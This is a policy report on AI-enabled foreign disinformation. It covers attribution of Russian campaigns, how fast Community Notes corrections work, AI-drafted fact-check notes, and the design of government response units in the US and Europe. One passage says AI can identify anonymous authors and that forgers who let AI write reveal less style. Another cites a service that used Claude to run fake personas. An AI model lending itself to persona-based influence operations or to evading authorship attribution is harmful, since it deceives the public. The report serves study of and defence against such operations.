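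Models can also identify human writers. Fable 5.2 correctly named who wrote 55 per cent of some 15,000 anonymous reviews of scientific papers that had never been public. It could do this because it knew the reviewers' other writing. Claude Opus 5.5 couldn't name who wrote any of the 91 stories by writers it didn't know. A forger who publishes nothing under their own name would probably be safe from identification, and one who lets AI do the writing reveals even less personal style.

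Public attribution therefore still depends on connections outside the text. Meyer summarises the evidence about who is behind Overload. Researchers at Clemson University and Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency think it is probably linked to the Social Design Agency and Struktura, two Russian companies that run influence campaigns for Russia's presidential administration. Overload shares tactics and distribution networks with the Social Design Agency's other work. One of the Telegram channels that spread Overload's fakes also appears in a leaked presentation by the organisation "Zentr S". Leaked Social Design Agency documents mention "Zentr S" in connection with disinformation work for the presidential administration.

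Each of these links is inconclusive. Different groups can copy each other's tactics or pay the same distributors, and a channel might appear in a presentation because the organisation controlled it, paid it or just admired it. This probably explains why official bodies choose their words carefully. Microsoft calls the group behind Overload Russian, but the French agency Viginum and the European Union's diplomatic service call the campaign only "pro-Russian".

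The evidence for a connection between Overload and the Social Design Agency arguably meets Dennis Kux's "grand jury" standard, if that means probable cause. It falls short of proof beyond reasonable doubt, which Schoen and Lamb think his group required. But outsiders can examine the leaked documents and the shared networks, so this evidence is easier to check than the FBI's secret source for the Olympic letters.

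The American government's most recent attribution gave the public much less evidence. In October 2026 Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes told Politico that Russia was using AI to discredit candidates in the midterm elections, citing a classified intelligence report they had received that week. In Meduza's account, the lawmakers relied on the report's authority and offered no evidence that readers could check. NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026) says that the *New York Times* had also cited intelligence assessments of new Russian operations a month earlier.

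They may well be right, since researchers outside government had already linked several of the fakes to Russian networks. But both men are Democrats, and the celebrity videos discouraged people from voting for Democrats, so sceptical voters had a reason to doubt the two men's claim. They also said that Russia might also target Republicans who supported Ukraine, and that the agencies had found no proven attempt to hack election systems. These details make the claim more credible, but it would still have failed Kux's test because the evidence was secret.

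### When real recordings are called fake

Convincing fakes also help people who want to deny something real. A politician caught on tape can say that AI made the recording. Researchers call this benefit the "liar's dividend". The Greek article *«Είναι AI»* ("It's AI") (Βλαχάκης, 2026) discusses genuine videos that people dismissed as AI-made, including cases involving Tesla and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu.

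Müller and Choong's listening game suggests that people are becoming more receptive to such denials. Players in 2026 recognised fake speech about as often as players in a 2021 study (71 per cent of the time, compared with 73). But they were more suspicious of real speech, which they recognised only 64 per cent of the time, down from 73.

The comparison is imperfect because different volunteers played each time and the real recordings seem to have come from different collections. Players of a game about fakes also expect to hear them, but an editor who has just received 20 emails from Operation Overload has a similar expectation.

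Poor detectors make it easier to deny that a real recording is genuine, because a liar can try several and publish only the convenient result. In Deshmukh and colleagues' test of 36 detectors, every real photograph was labelled fake by at least one of them. Signed provenance records can help show that a recording is real, but only if the recording device creates them. Otherwise the best defence is often the original file, a second recording from another angle or a witness.

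Officials can cause the same confusion while trying to fight disinformation. On 21 October 2026, four days after serious riots in France, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign political leaders of spreading AI-generated images and false stories about the riots. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that he didn't identify the images. Some may well have been fake, but the riots were real, and his general accusation gave people an excuse to dismiss genuine footage. If he had identified even one image, reporters could have looked for its source.

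## When does exposing or correcting a fake help, and how fast must it happen?

A correction helps most in the first few hours, while people are still passing a fake on. After about a day it does little to limit the spread, though editors and officials can still use it. Naming the sponsor usually takes longer and is likely to change the sponsor's behaviour only if the sponsor has something to lose.

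### Corrections, warnings and labels

Researchers know more about corrections than about any other response to influence operations. In *Counter-FIMI*, a review of the evidence written for NATO StratCom COE, Colley (2026) concludes that fact-checks reduce belief in false claims overall, despite occasional fears that a correction might strengthen the false belief. (FIMI, or "foreign information manipulation and interference", is the European Union's term for this kind of activity.)

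Colley is more guarded about other measures. Prebunking may make people less susceptible to false claims they meet later. Labels that call a claim false, or identify a foreign influence operation as its source, may reduce how far it spreads. Few studies of these measures come from poorer countries, and researchers know little about how long the effects last or how several measures work together. Researchers have also concentrated on measures that are easy to test. They can show a label to half of a sample, but can't test sanctions or criminal charges that way.

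The best evidence about behaviour outside the laboratory comes from Community Notes on X. Volunteers write short notes, usually with sources, about posts they think are misleading. Other volunteers rate the notes, and X shows a note to everyone only if raters who normally disagree with each other find it helpful.

X tested the notes in a randomised experiment when it introduced them. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the notes cut individual decisions to like or repost misleading posts by 25 to 34 per cent. An internal analysis also found that readers who saw a note were less likely to agree with the post. Both results come from X, which runs the system.

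Two outside studies measured the effect on whole posts, which can be larger because a person who decides not to repost something also keeps it from their followers. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, collected 237,677 posts from October 2022 to June 2024 and compared those that received a visible note with similar posts whose proposed notes never appeared. Visible notes cut further reposts by 62 per cent.

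Slaughter and colleagues followed 40,078 posts from spring 2023. To estimate what would have happened to each post with a visible note if it had not had one, they combined several other posts that had spread in the same way until the note appeared. Compared with this estimate, notes reduced further reposts by 46 per cent and likes by 44 per cent, but views by only 13.5 per cent. Many people still saw the posts but were less willing to pass them on.

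Neither study assigned notes at random, and posts whose notes failed may have been less clearly false. Both teams ran placebo tests and found no effect where there should have been none.

### Why the first hours matter

Over a post's whole life, the effect was much smaller. Chuai and colleagues estimate that notes prevented 15.3 per cent of all reposts, and Slaughter and colleagues estimate 11.6 per cent. Most notes appeared too late to prevent more. In the study by Chuai and colleagues, the median note became visible 18.1 hours after the post. On average, posts with notes received half the reposts from their first 36 hours within the first 6.25 hours.

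The total effect depends on two things:

total reduction = share of reposts still to come × reduction in those reposts

Slaughter and colleagues report both reductions for fast and slow notes, so dividing one by the other gives the share of reposts still to come when a note appeared.

| Time from post to visible note | Fall in later reposts | Fall in total reposts | Share still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
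| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | 50% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | 28% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | 11% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% | 2% |

A note that took one to two days to appear still had most of a fast note's effect on the rate of reposting, but by then there were few reposts left to prevent. The slow notes may also have concerned different kinds of posts, so speed may not explain the whole difference. Chuai and colleagues also simulated what would have happened if every note had appeared when its post was the same age. Notes at two hours would have prevented 53.1 per cent of all reposts, but notes after 24 hours would have had no statistically significant effect.

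Very late notes can increase the attention a post gets. Posts that received a note only after more than 47 hours gained 13.6 per cent more new views and 27 per cent more new replies than expected over the next two days, although their new likes fell by 22 per cent.

The effect of a note lasted as long as researchers measured it. Chuai and colleagues found that the reduction in reposts grew from 39 per cent in the first hour to 68 per cent in the twelfth, and Slaughter and colleagues followed posts for 48 hours. Notes also roughly doubled the odds that someone would delete their own misleading post. These results don't show what readers believed a month later. Slaughter and colleagues warn that seeing a false claim can make people more likely to accept it later, even if they doubted it at first.

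Notes that raised concerns about altered media had some of the largest effects. But notes did less to slow posts from accounts with many followers, which can spread a fake furthest (a 56 per cent reduction, compared with 69 per cent for smaller accounts). In the data that Chuai and colleagues collected, only about one in ten proposed notes ever appeared.

### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let AI programs propose notes, which human volunteers still rate. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), the team that runs the system reports that the daily number of notes rated helpful had risen by 86 per cent a year later. In June 2026, X's own program wrote 52 per cent of the notes rated helpful.

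The programs find posts through lists of posts that users have questioned. A post can join the longest list after one user asks X's chatbot, Grok, whether it is true. Half the posts on that list joined within about three hours of publication, and a tenth within nine minutes. The shortest list requires several formal requests for a note, and its median post was ten hours old when it joined. An AI program can therefore start early if it accepts weak evidence that a post is wrong. The company's program drafted notes for only a minority of posts on the longest list, because it first filtered out those unlikely to earn a helpful note.

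These times show when drafting could start, not when the public saw a note. A note needs about ten ratings before it can appear, so the supply of volunteer raters now probably limits speed more than the writing does. The company's program deletes its own weak notes, sometimes after only three ratings, to save the raters' time.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) compared 1,614 notes their program wrote between November 2025 and January 2026 with 1,332 notes people wrote on the same group of posts. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale. This advantage shrank towards both political extremes, and faster on the right. It was also smaller when the same person rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. Of these comparisons, 71 per cent were ties, 16 per cent favoured the AI note and 13 per cent favoured the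 human note.

Thirteen per cent of the AI notes became visible to the public, compared with 18 per cent of those written by people. This may be because the AI notes came later and collected fewer ratings. The program had to wait for users to flag a post, while people could write whenever they liked.

The AI notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, which the program had no special tools to check. The program also sometimes took jokes and satire literally. Among raters who criticised a note, 37 per cent called the AI notes unnecessary, while 26 per cent said this of human notes. The AI notes were also harder to read, and Slaughter and colleagues found that simpler notes were associated with larger falls in reposting. A response unit that uses AI to draft corrections would need someone to decide whether a correction is necessary and to shorten it.

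### Three hours in Bucks County

On 24 October 2024, twelve days before the American presidential election, a video appeared to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, sorting postal ballots, tearing up votes for Donald Trump and leaving votes for Kamala Harris alone. The video spread quickly that afternoon, according to an Associated Press report carried by CJME, and accusations of fraud followed.

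Jennifer Schorn, the county's district attorney, told NBC Philadelphia that she first worried someone really was destroying ballots. Officials could settle the question quickly because they had the county's genuine envelopes and ballots, which were different from the ones in the video. Local election officials and law enforcement debunked the video within three hours (Goldin, Catalini and Swenson, 2024).

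The denial also came from people whom suspicious voters had reason to trust. Schorn was a registered Republican, the election board's statement was bipartisan, and the county's Republican Party also called the video fake, according to WHYY's *Russian actors made fake video depicting mail-in ballots for Trump being destroyed*. Community Notes is meant to work similarly by requiring agreement between people who usually disagree.

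On Friday, three federal agencies said that Russian actors had made and spread the video. By then it had hundreds of thousands of views on X, New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported. That total doesn't show how many people watched the video before the county's denial, or how many viewers ever heard about the denial.

The table compares this response with three Cold War cases, counting from each fake's first appearance.

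| Case | First known response | Public statement blaming Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| Letters to Olympic committees, July 1984 | CIA assessment for officials, about two weeks | Four to six weeks |
| Rome telegrams about the attack on the Pope, July 1983 | Action by the embassy in Rome, immediate | About two months |
| AIDS story, July 1983 | Protests to Soviet officials, date of the first unclear | About four years |
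| Bucks County video, October 2024 | Public denial by the county, within three hours | About one day |

The Cold War delays had different causes. In the Olympic case, the working group had to protect an informant. It exposed the Rome telegrams in a special report, which it published only occasionally. Nobody could disprove the AIDS story by producing a genuine document. A delay of weeks also mattered less when forgeries spread by post and newspaper.

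A response three hours after a post appears on X is early enough to matter, because a typical misleading post that later gets a visible note still has more than half of its reposts to come. After a day it has few left, so the federal statement probably did little to limit the video's spread there. The statement was still useful because it told voters who was responsible, which the White House's denial of the Carter memorandum in 1980 did not do.

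### Two statements, two kinds of mistake

The county's statement addressed whether the video was authentic, while the federal one addressed who was behind it. In their joint statement, ODNI (2024), the office that oversees American intelligence, and its partners based their conclusion on "information available" to the intelligence agencies and on earlier Russian videos. The public could compare the videos but could not check the agencies' information.

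Tuquero (2024), in *Video doesn't show election worker ripping ballots in a Pennsylvania county*, reported on the same Friday that an outside media forensics specialist had reached a similar conclusion without secret information, linking the video's story to the Russian network Storm-1516. This made the federal claim more credible. But both judgements relied partly on resemblance, and someone else could imitate a known network's style.

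Schorn was right to check the video before she dismissed it. If the ballots had been real, an instant denial would have helped hide a crime and given voters good reason to distrust the next denial.

A simple rule shows how much certainty an official needs. Let p be the probability that an item is fake, B the good done by saying so now if it is, and L the harm done by saying so if it is real. Speaking does more good than harm on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)L, which means:

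p > L / (B + L)

If a wrong denial does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the official should be more than 90 per cent sure that the item is fake before denying it. If the official waits until half the spreading is over, the benefit of a denial falls by about half and the required certainty rises to 95 per cent, so waiting makes sense only if the extra time brings better evidence. The county's comparison of envelopes gave very strong evidence within three hours.

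Attribution has different risks. A wrong accusation could damage relations with another government or make critics at home look like foreign agents. The benefits of attribution also last longer, because prosecutors, diplomats and sanctions officials can use a well-supported finding weeks later. There is usually little reason to delay a denial until investigators have identified the culprit. In 1983, the working group nearly attributed the Thatcher tape too hastily.

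### A sponsor's contractor that welcomed exposure

One argument for attribution is that it makes a campaign harder or more expensive for its sponsor. The Russian campaign Doppelganger, which published false stories on copies of well-known news websites, is a strong test of this. EU DisinfoLab dates the wider operation to at least February 2022 and links it to the Russian contractors Struktura and the Social Design Agency.

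In September 2024 the US Justice Department published extensive evidence about Doppelganger. A few weeks later, the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that it had received hacked documents from inside the operation. Thomas Rid, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, studied them for a *Foreign Affairs* article, "The Lies Russia Tells Itself", which he discussed with Lawfare. He found that the operation's staff had counted being exposed by the West as proof of success.

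This makes sense for a contractor, which had to persuade the Russian presidential administration that the campaign was worth paying for. According to CEPA, a Washington policy institute, the leaked documents credit the agency with 33.9 million fabricated comments on social media in the first four months of 2024. That number measures output, not whether anyone changed their mind. A public warning from a Western government was much better advertising, because it seemed to show that an independent observer was worried about the campaign.

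*Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025) examined more than 3,000 of the leaked documents and concluded that observers had overestimated the campaign's impact and that countermeasures had not worked as intended. The agency had used the countermeasures to strengthen its own position.

The operation also survived. Recorded Future (2024), a threat intelligence company, found that the agency had been running a second campaign alongside Doppelganger since at least December 2023. CeMAS (2024), a German research organisation, reported in November that Doppelganger material was still on X, although people had reported such campaigns to the platform and the European Union had opened a review. Britain imposed sanctions on both companies. According to Colley, EU DisinfoLab found in 2026 that the Social Design Agency was still using intermediaries in Estonia, web hosting in the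 Netherlands and advertising services in Ireland.

Storm-1516 did not stop either. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian influence network produces videos falsely depicting 2024 election fraud*, the network also made a video in which supposed Haitian immigrants said they would vote more than once in Georgia. That video too received hundreds of thousands of views. Two years later, researchers linked the network to the Talarico video.

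Exposure seems to work better when it makes the operators lose something they can't easily replace. In 2024 an American indictment alleged that the Russian broadcaster RT had secretly channelled about $10 million to Tenet Media, a company that made videos for American audiences. Tenet closed and lost a YouTube channel with 316,000 subscribers. Doppelganger's operators lost much less when a site disappeared, and many of their copied sites were so basic that the operators may have expected to lose them.

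The European Union's ban on RT in March 2022 falls between these cases. Colley reports that visits to RT's site from search engines fell by 100 per cent and visits from social media by 70 per cent, but total worldwide traffic fell by only 18 per cent. RT then set up mirror sites, which took some time and money.

The 1987 case turned out differently because Mikhail Gorbachev needed American goodwill for a summit and a treaty. The Russian presidential administration, at war with a country the West was arming, had much less goodwill to protect. The agency stood to gain from publicity.

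The leak can't show that exposure did more harm than good. People who wanted to impress their employer wrote many of the documents, and the Kremlin might have kept paying the agency anyway. Exposure can also help other audiences, such as the fact-checkers whom Operation Overload targets, by giving them technical details like web addresses, accounts and methods. Dramatic claims about a campaign's power add little for these audiences and are what its operators want to hear. A report that includes evidence that a campaign reached few people gives the operators less to boast about.

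### When to say nothing

The State Department officials who didn't want to "dignify" forgeries with a comment were sometimes right, because a press conference can introduce a fake to people who would never have seen it. Slaughter and colleagues found that even Community Notes sometimes slightly increased the spread of posts that had received few reposts. Colley writes that Doppelganger and the Chinese campaign Spamouflage arguably received far more attention than their effects deserved. Operation Overload seeks such attention.

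A unit therefore needs a way to judge when a fake has spread far enough to warrant a response. Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* (Brookings Institution, 2020) sorts influence operations into six categories by how far they have spread. Nimmo designed the scale to compare operations, but the last column of this table suggests how a unit might use it to choose responses.

| Category | How far the operation has spread | Possible response |
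|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Record it and tell the platform |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | Check whether it is fake and warn the person it targets |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Prepare a denial and answer journalists who ask |
| 4 | Mainstream media repeat it | Issue the denial |
| 5 | Celebrities or politicians repeat it | Issue the denial and contact them directly |
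| 6 | It leads to official action or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | Issue the denial and alert anyone who may act on it or be in danger |

A unit that waits until category 4 to check an item may miss the hours when a denial works best. If it has already checked the item quietly, it can respond within minutes. A note attached to a post can be used at a lower category than a press conference, because it mainly reaches people who are already looking at the fake.

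Some fakes justify a faster public response than their category suggests. A false claim about where to vote can do harm on election day before any newspaper reports it, and a threat against a named person can be dangerous even if few people see it. Officials should also leave their own response out of the score, because otherwise announcing an investigation would move the operation into category 6 and seem to confirm its importance.

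The scale works least well for operations that don't need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) gives the example of a commercial service whose operation Anthropic reported in April 2025. The service used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, to help run fake social media personas for its clients. These personas were meant to build relationships and join communities, so view counts were a poor measure of their influence. The paper proposes also measuring conversations between people and AI, involvement in communities, and information held inside AI models.

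The KGB's private forgeries would have caused the same problem. A forged letter that an officer showed to one foreign minister would have stayed in the lowest category until the minister acted on it, then jumped to the highest. By then a denial might have been too late. A unit responding to fakes like these needs to know who has seen them, even if only one person has.

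## How should a government response unit be built?

A government unit should investigate covert foreign operations, publish evidence that outsiders can check, and have no say over what citizens post. It also needs a legal duty to publish, because without one the next minister can quietly end the work. After 2016 the United States built several units, some with far more money and staff than the Cold War working group had. By the November 2026 midterm elections it had closed or shrunk all of them.

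### What the United States built after 2016

President Barack Obama ordered the State Department to set up the Global Engagement Center in March 2016 to counter terrorist propaganda abroad. That December Congress widened its job to include countering propaganda and disinformation by foreign states and other groups, and in 2018 it told the center to "lead" and "direct" the work of other agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Termination of the State Department’s Global Engagement Center* (2024).

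The center never managed to lead other agencies. In 2022 the State Department's inspector general found that it mostly supported them, and that some had better-funded programmes of their own. Its lines of authority were unclear, and it quarrelled with other offices in the department. The Washington Times (2022) reported that it had 167 staff, most of them contractors, and a budget of over $74 million, but had lacked a presidentially appointed leader for nearly half its existence. The inspector general still judged it "generally effective" at supporting its partners.

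By the end of 2024 the center had about 120 staff and a budget of $61 million a year. CyberScoop's *State Department’s disinformation office to close after funding nixed in NDAA* (2024) reported that officials complained this was too little to buy the tools they wanted for detecting AI-altered pictures and video. Supporters in Congress proposed extending the center to 2031 and barring it from funding groups that engaged in partisan activity or unconstitutional censorship. Congress rejected both proposals, and the center's authority expired on 23 December 2024.

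The State Department moved some of the work to a new office for Counter Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference (R/FIMI). Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the office on 16 April 2025, accusing it of silencing Americans (The Hill, *Rubio ends controversial State Department hub tracking foreign disinformation*, 2025). He said it cost more than $50 million a year (The Express Tribune, 2025).

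The first Trump administration created the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force to deal with campaigns by Russia and other countries (Fortune, 2025). The task force investigated these campaigns and shared what it learned with state officials and social media companies. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it on 5 February 2025, her first day in office. In her memo, she cited the "risks of further weaponization and abuses of prosecutorial discretion" as one reason (CyberScoop, 2025).

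The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps states protect their voting systems. In the same month, it put its foreign disinformation staff and ten regional election security advisers on leave, NPR reported (2025). Mike Moser, an election specialist who resigned after the agency froze this work, told CNN (2026) that losing the partnerships with election officials was "a tragedy".

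The Foreign Malign Influence Center was part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Wikipedia's *Foreign Malign Influence Center* dates the center's founding law to December 2019 and its opening to September 2022. Before the 2024 election, the center published regular warnings about foreign operations, including a forged video about ballots in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, cut it back and moved its main functions elsewhere. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* argues that two other intelligence bodies already did the same work and projects savings of at least $7 million a year. Emerson Brooking, a disinformation researcher at the Atlantic Council, disputed that the center was redundant and said Gabbard was ending it "in all but name" (Arab News' *Trump slashing intelligence office workforce and cutting budget by over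 $700 million*).

| Unit | Published size or cost | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Global Engagement Center | 167 staff and $74 million (2022); about 120 staff and $61 million (2024) | Authority expired, December 2024 |
| R/FIMI | Over $50 million a year, according to Rubio | Closed, April 2025 |
| FBI task force | No figure in these accounts | Disbanded, February 2025 |
| CISA's election disinformation work | More than a dozen staff, plus ten regional advisers | Staff put on leave, February 2025 |
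| Foreign Malign Influence Center | Savings of at least $7 million a year from the cut | Reduced, August 2025 |

### The gaps before the 2026 midterms

American intelligence agencies kept watching foreign operations after these cuts, but they became less able to warn anybody about them. CNN interviewed nearly a dozen election security experts and reported on 1 November 2026 that the channels for passing warnings to election officials were "at their weakest since the 2016 vote" (quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats*, 2026).

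State officials and companies had said much the same in October, when both reported getting less federal help, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say*. Several state officials told NOTUS that CISA had reduced its support (*States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled*).

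These complaints come from people who had lost a service, and none of them shows how many warnings failed to arrive. Private researchers, fact-checkers and journalists also did some of the work, and they dealt with the false accusation against James Talarico within about a day. But they can't read intercepted messages and have no duty to call a county clerk.

Restoring the old channels might not be enough, because many recipients no longer trust the sender. In June 2026 voting officials feared that the Department of Homeland Security would try to undermine results that President Trump disliked (Parks, *Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections*, 2026). By July, states had begun building their own networks (Johnson, *States are building their own election defense networks as federal support evaporates*, 2026). In October the senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence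 committees were preparing for Trump to blame foreign interference for results he didn't like, and they wanted intelligence officials to be reachable immediately if he did (News From The States, *Dems in Congress say they’re wary Trump won't accept results of election*, 2026). A response unit could be used to make false claims of foreign interference, so its design has to guard against that as well as against failing to report real operations.

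### The case against such units

Critics of these units object that a government able to label speech as foreign manipulation will be tempted to apply the label to its opponents, and that it can do this without passing a law or going to court. They can make this objection while accepting that foreign operations exist.

Much of the damage could happen in private. Social media companies depend on the government for favourable laws and regulation, so an official's request to review a post may put pressure on them even without a threat. The person whose post disappears may never learn that an official was involved, and so can't challenge the decision. During the 2020 election, CISA forwarded posts to the companies that state and local officials had reported as false, a practice called "switchboarding". CISA left the decision to the companies, but many of the posts came from Americans.

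The critics' best example is the *New York Post*'s October 2020 story about a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, Joe Biden's son. Twitter blocked links to the story, and many former intelligence officials said it looked like a Russian operation, but the laptop was genuine. ODNI says that shortly before Twitter blocked the links, the forerunner of the Foreign Malign Influence Center coordinated with Twitter, Facebook and Google on their responses to the story. If that is right, a body set up to protect an election from foreign deception helped companies limit the spread of a true story about a candidate's family.

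Critics of the Global Engagement Center objected instead to how it spent its money. Much of its budget went to grants, and one recipient was the Global Disinformation Index, the organisation behind the 2026 tests of chatbots and data voids. The index also rated American news outlets for advertisers and ranked several conservative ones among the riskiest. Two of them, the Daily Wire and the Federalist, joined Texas in suing the State Department. The Texas Attorney General accused the center of damaging the "business viability" of domestic news organisations by paying for censorship technology. Kaminsky (2025), who had investigated the center's ties to outside groups, argued in *Obama’s ‘Censorship’ Office Goes Bankrupt* that it had broken its mandate to work only overseas.

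Foreign operations are also hard to separate from citizens' speech, because they usually repeat opinions that real people already hold and that are therefore likely to spread. If analysts treat agreement with a Russian narrative as a warning sign, they will flag every American who opposes military aid to Ukraine. The White House made a similar mistake about the nuclear freeze movement in 1982. A unit's remit can also widen over time. In 2023 Avril Haines, Gabbard's predecessor, told senators that the Foreign Malign Influence Center handled not only election threats but also "disinformation more generally".

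### What the units' defenders reply

The Global Engagement Center's leaders told reporters that they actively excluded data on Americans from their analysis. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of the actions at issue in the lawsuits were allegedly unrelated to the center's grants. This defence is only partly convincing, because a grant for foreign work also helps pay an organisation's running costs and gives it credibility through its association with the government.

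The defence of the Foreign Malign Influence Center is stronger. According to Just Security's *What Just Happened?*, the center did not recommend censoring any source or tell citizens what to believe. It also publicised Iranian attempts to harm Trump's campaign, which is hard to reconcile with a plot against him. In its fact sheet, ODNI accuses "the previous administration" of using the center and its forerunners for censorship, but its main example is from October 2020, when Trump was president.

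This suggests that the units differed and that the evidence against one can't simply be applied to the others, though it doesn't show that the companies felt free to ignore official requests. The charge of secret pressure fits the private contacts with platforms much better than it fits a public warning that a video is fake.

### What the courts have decided

In May 2024, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* that officials may criticise speech and try to persuade companies, but may not threaten them into punishing or suppressing it. The Court has not said whether these units broke that rule.

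A month later the court decided *Murthy v. Missouri*. Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals had accused the White House, CISA and other agencies of coercing platforms to remove posts, many of them about Covid-19. Six justices held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case. To get an order against future conduct, the plaintiffs had to show that a particular agency was likely to cause the removal of their own posts. The majority found that the platforms had independent reasons to moderate content and had often used their own judgement. Because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the majority did not rule on whether the government had violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The three dissenters thought it had, and called the conduct "blatantly unconstitutional".

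The case ended in March 2026 with a consent decree. According to MTSU's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*, it permanently bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and CISA from coercing social media companies to remove content. Particle News instead gives the ban a term of ten years, and reports that the decree protects only the individual plaintiffs and the official accounts of the two states. Agencies may still share information with platforms or call a post wrong, provided they don't threaten punishment.

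In April 2026 the State Department settled the Daily Wire's lawsuit and promised not to use technology to "suppress, censor, demonetize, or downgrade" Americans' protected speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *Daily Wire, Trump State Department Resolve Censorship Claims* (2026). The government settled another case, *Berenson v. Biden*, in May (Justice Department, 2026).

The settlements are weak evidence for the critics' long-standing claims, though critics cite them as confirmation. By 2026 the defendant was an administration that agreed with the plaintiffs, and no judge tested the facts at a trial. The settlements may also have little practical effect on a future unit, because publishing a forgery with an account of its errors remains lawful, and that was nearly all the working group did.

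### How Britain, France, Sweden and the EU do it

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, announced a National Centre for Information Defence at the United Nations on 22 September 2026. He said it would "detect, attribute and disrupt" information attacks by hostile states, and complained that Russia had forged the branding of 28 British organisations, including the BBC. The centre will work with intelligence agencies, the police and social media companies (Markovic, 2026, *UK gears up for fight against Russia's disinformation machine*).

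The unit had critics within weeks. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) of 21 October describes coordinated attacks on it as a censorship body, and calls for the government to spell out what it will and won't do. That demand is reasonable, even if some of the people making it are not, because "disrupt" could mean asking a host to shut down a fake BBC site or taking covert action. Campaigners had already accused an earlier British team, the Counter Disinformation Unit, of monitoring politicians and academics who criticised pandemic policy.

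France separates the analysts from the people who act on their findings. VIGINUM, created in 2021, belongs to a defence and security secretariat under the prime minister. It studies public online content for cases that combine a threat to the nation's fundamental interests, clearly false or misleading claims, artificial or coordinated spread, and foreign involvement. A committee of outsiders, including a senior judge, oversees its ethics and methods. VIGINUM cannot order anyone to remove a post. In late 2026 the media regulator, Arcom, formally required Meta, Telegram and X to block accounts of Russian media under EU sanctions, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* of 2 December.

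The French foreign ministry handles quick replies through French Response, an X account it has run since September 2025. The account answers false claims about France, often sarcastically. Its replies come out much faster than a VIGINUM report and are far more likely to amuse people, but jokes can't present the evidence an attribution needs. Because the account is separate from VIGINUM, a diplomat's bad joke doesn't damage the analysts' reputation.

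Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency opened in January 2022. It analyses foreign influence operations, trains officials and journalists, and tries to make the public harder to deceive. It covers only foreign operations and cannot remove posts. The restriction to foreign operations proved awkward in an early case, when claims that Swedish social services were kidnapping Muslim children spread abroad and attracted extremists. But the claims drew on the complaints of real parents in Sweden, and officials could deny the kidnappings without calling those parents foreign agents.

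The EU divides the work among several bodies. A team in its diplomatic service has worked on Russian disinformation since 2015, and it runs a public database called EUvsDisinfo. Member states have shared warnings through a Rapid Alert System since 2019, and the European Commission can fine platforms that break EU law. In 2018, after three Dutch news outlets sued, the team had to withdraw database entries that accused the outlets of spreading disinformation. The Dutch parliament then called for EUvsDisinfo to close.

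| Body | Who controls it | Main powers | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK National Centre for Information Defence | Not yet clear | Detection, attribution and "disruption" | Nothing yet |
| VIGINUM, France | Secretariat under the prime minister, with an outside ethics committee | Analysis of public content | Technical reports |
| Psychological Defence Agency, Sweden | Separate government agency | Analysis, training and advice | Studies, guides and public campaigns |
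| EU diplomatic service | The EU's foreign policy chief | Analysis and alerts to member states | A database and regular threat reports |

Nobody has shown that any of these bodies reduces foreign deception more than the others. The OECD has still suggested that the Netherlands draw on the French, Swedish and Lithuanian models for its own unit. Comparing the bodies is more useful for finding ways a unit can lose public confidence than for identifying the most effective model.

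### Whose fakes should it investigate?

The best-supported part of the working group's design is its narrow remit, which Schoen and Lamb give as one reason for its success. Congress, by contrast, twice enlarged the Global Engagement Center's task without giving it enough authority over the agencies it was supposed to direct.

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, welcomed the British centre but warned that it would do nothing about domestic misinformation, which falls outside its narrow remit. In July 2025, her committee had recommended a single body to counter state disinformation. She is right that a domestic rumour can do as much harm as a Russian one. But a ministry that decides which of its own citizens' claims are misinformation will soon be judging its critics. Other bodies, such as electoral commissions and health services, can correct the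 facts they are responsible for.

A response unit can quickly move into domestic politics. When Poland's government launched its own centre in 2026, the new head, a former deputy minister, named a far-right Polish politician, Grzegorz Braun, as a threat to state security. The head may have had good grounds, but Braun's supporters now have a reason to dismiss everything the centre publishes about Russia.

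The harder problem is that nobody knows in the first hours whether a fake is foreign. A unit that must prove foreign origin before it speaks will be too late to slow the fake. In the Bucks County case, the county issued the denial and left the attribution to federal agencies, which suggests a way round this. A national unit could give technical help to any public body a fake impersonates, and speak publicly itself only when there is good evidence of a foreign operation.

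### Who should run it?

Each obvious host for a response unit has a weakness. A foreign ministry knows the countries where fakes appear but tries to avoid disputes with them. An intelligence agency has the best information but also the most reason to keep it secret. An interior ministry can reach local officials, but it also polices the people who will read its warnings.

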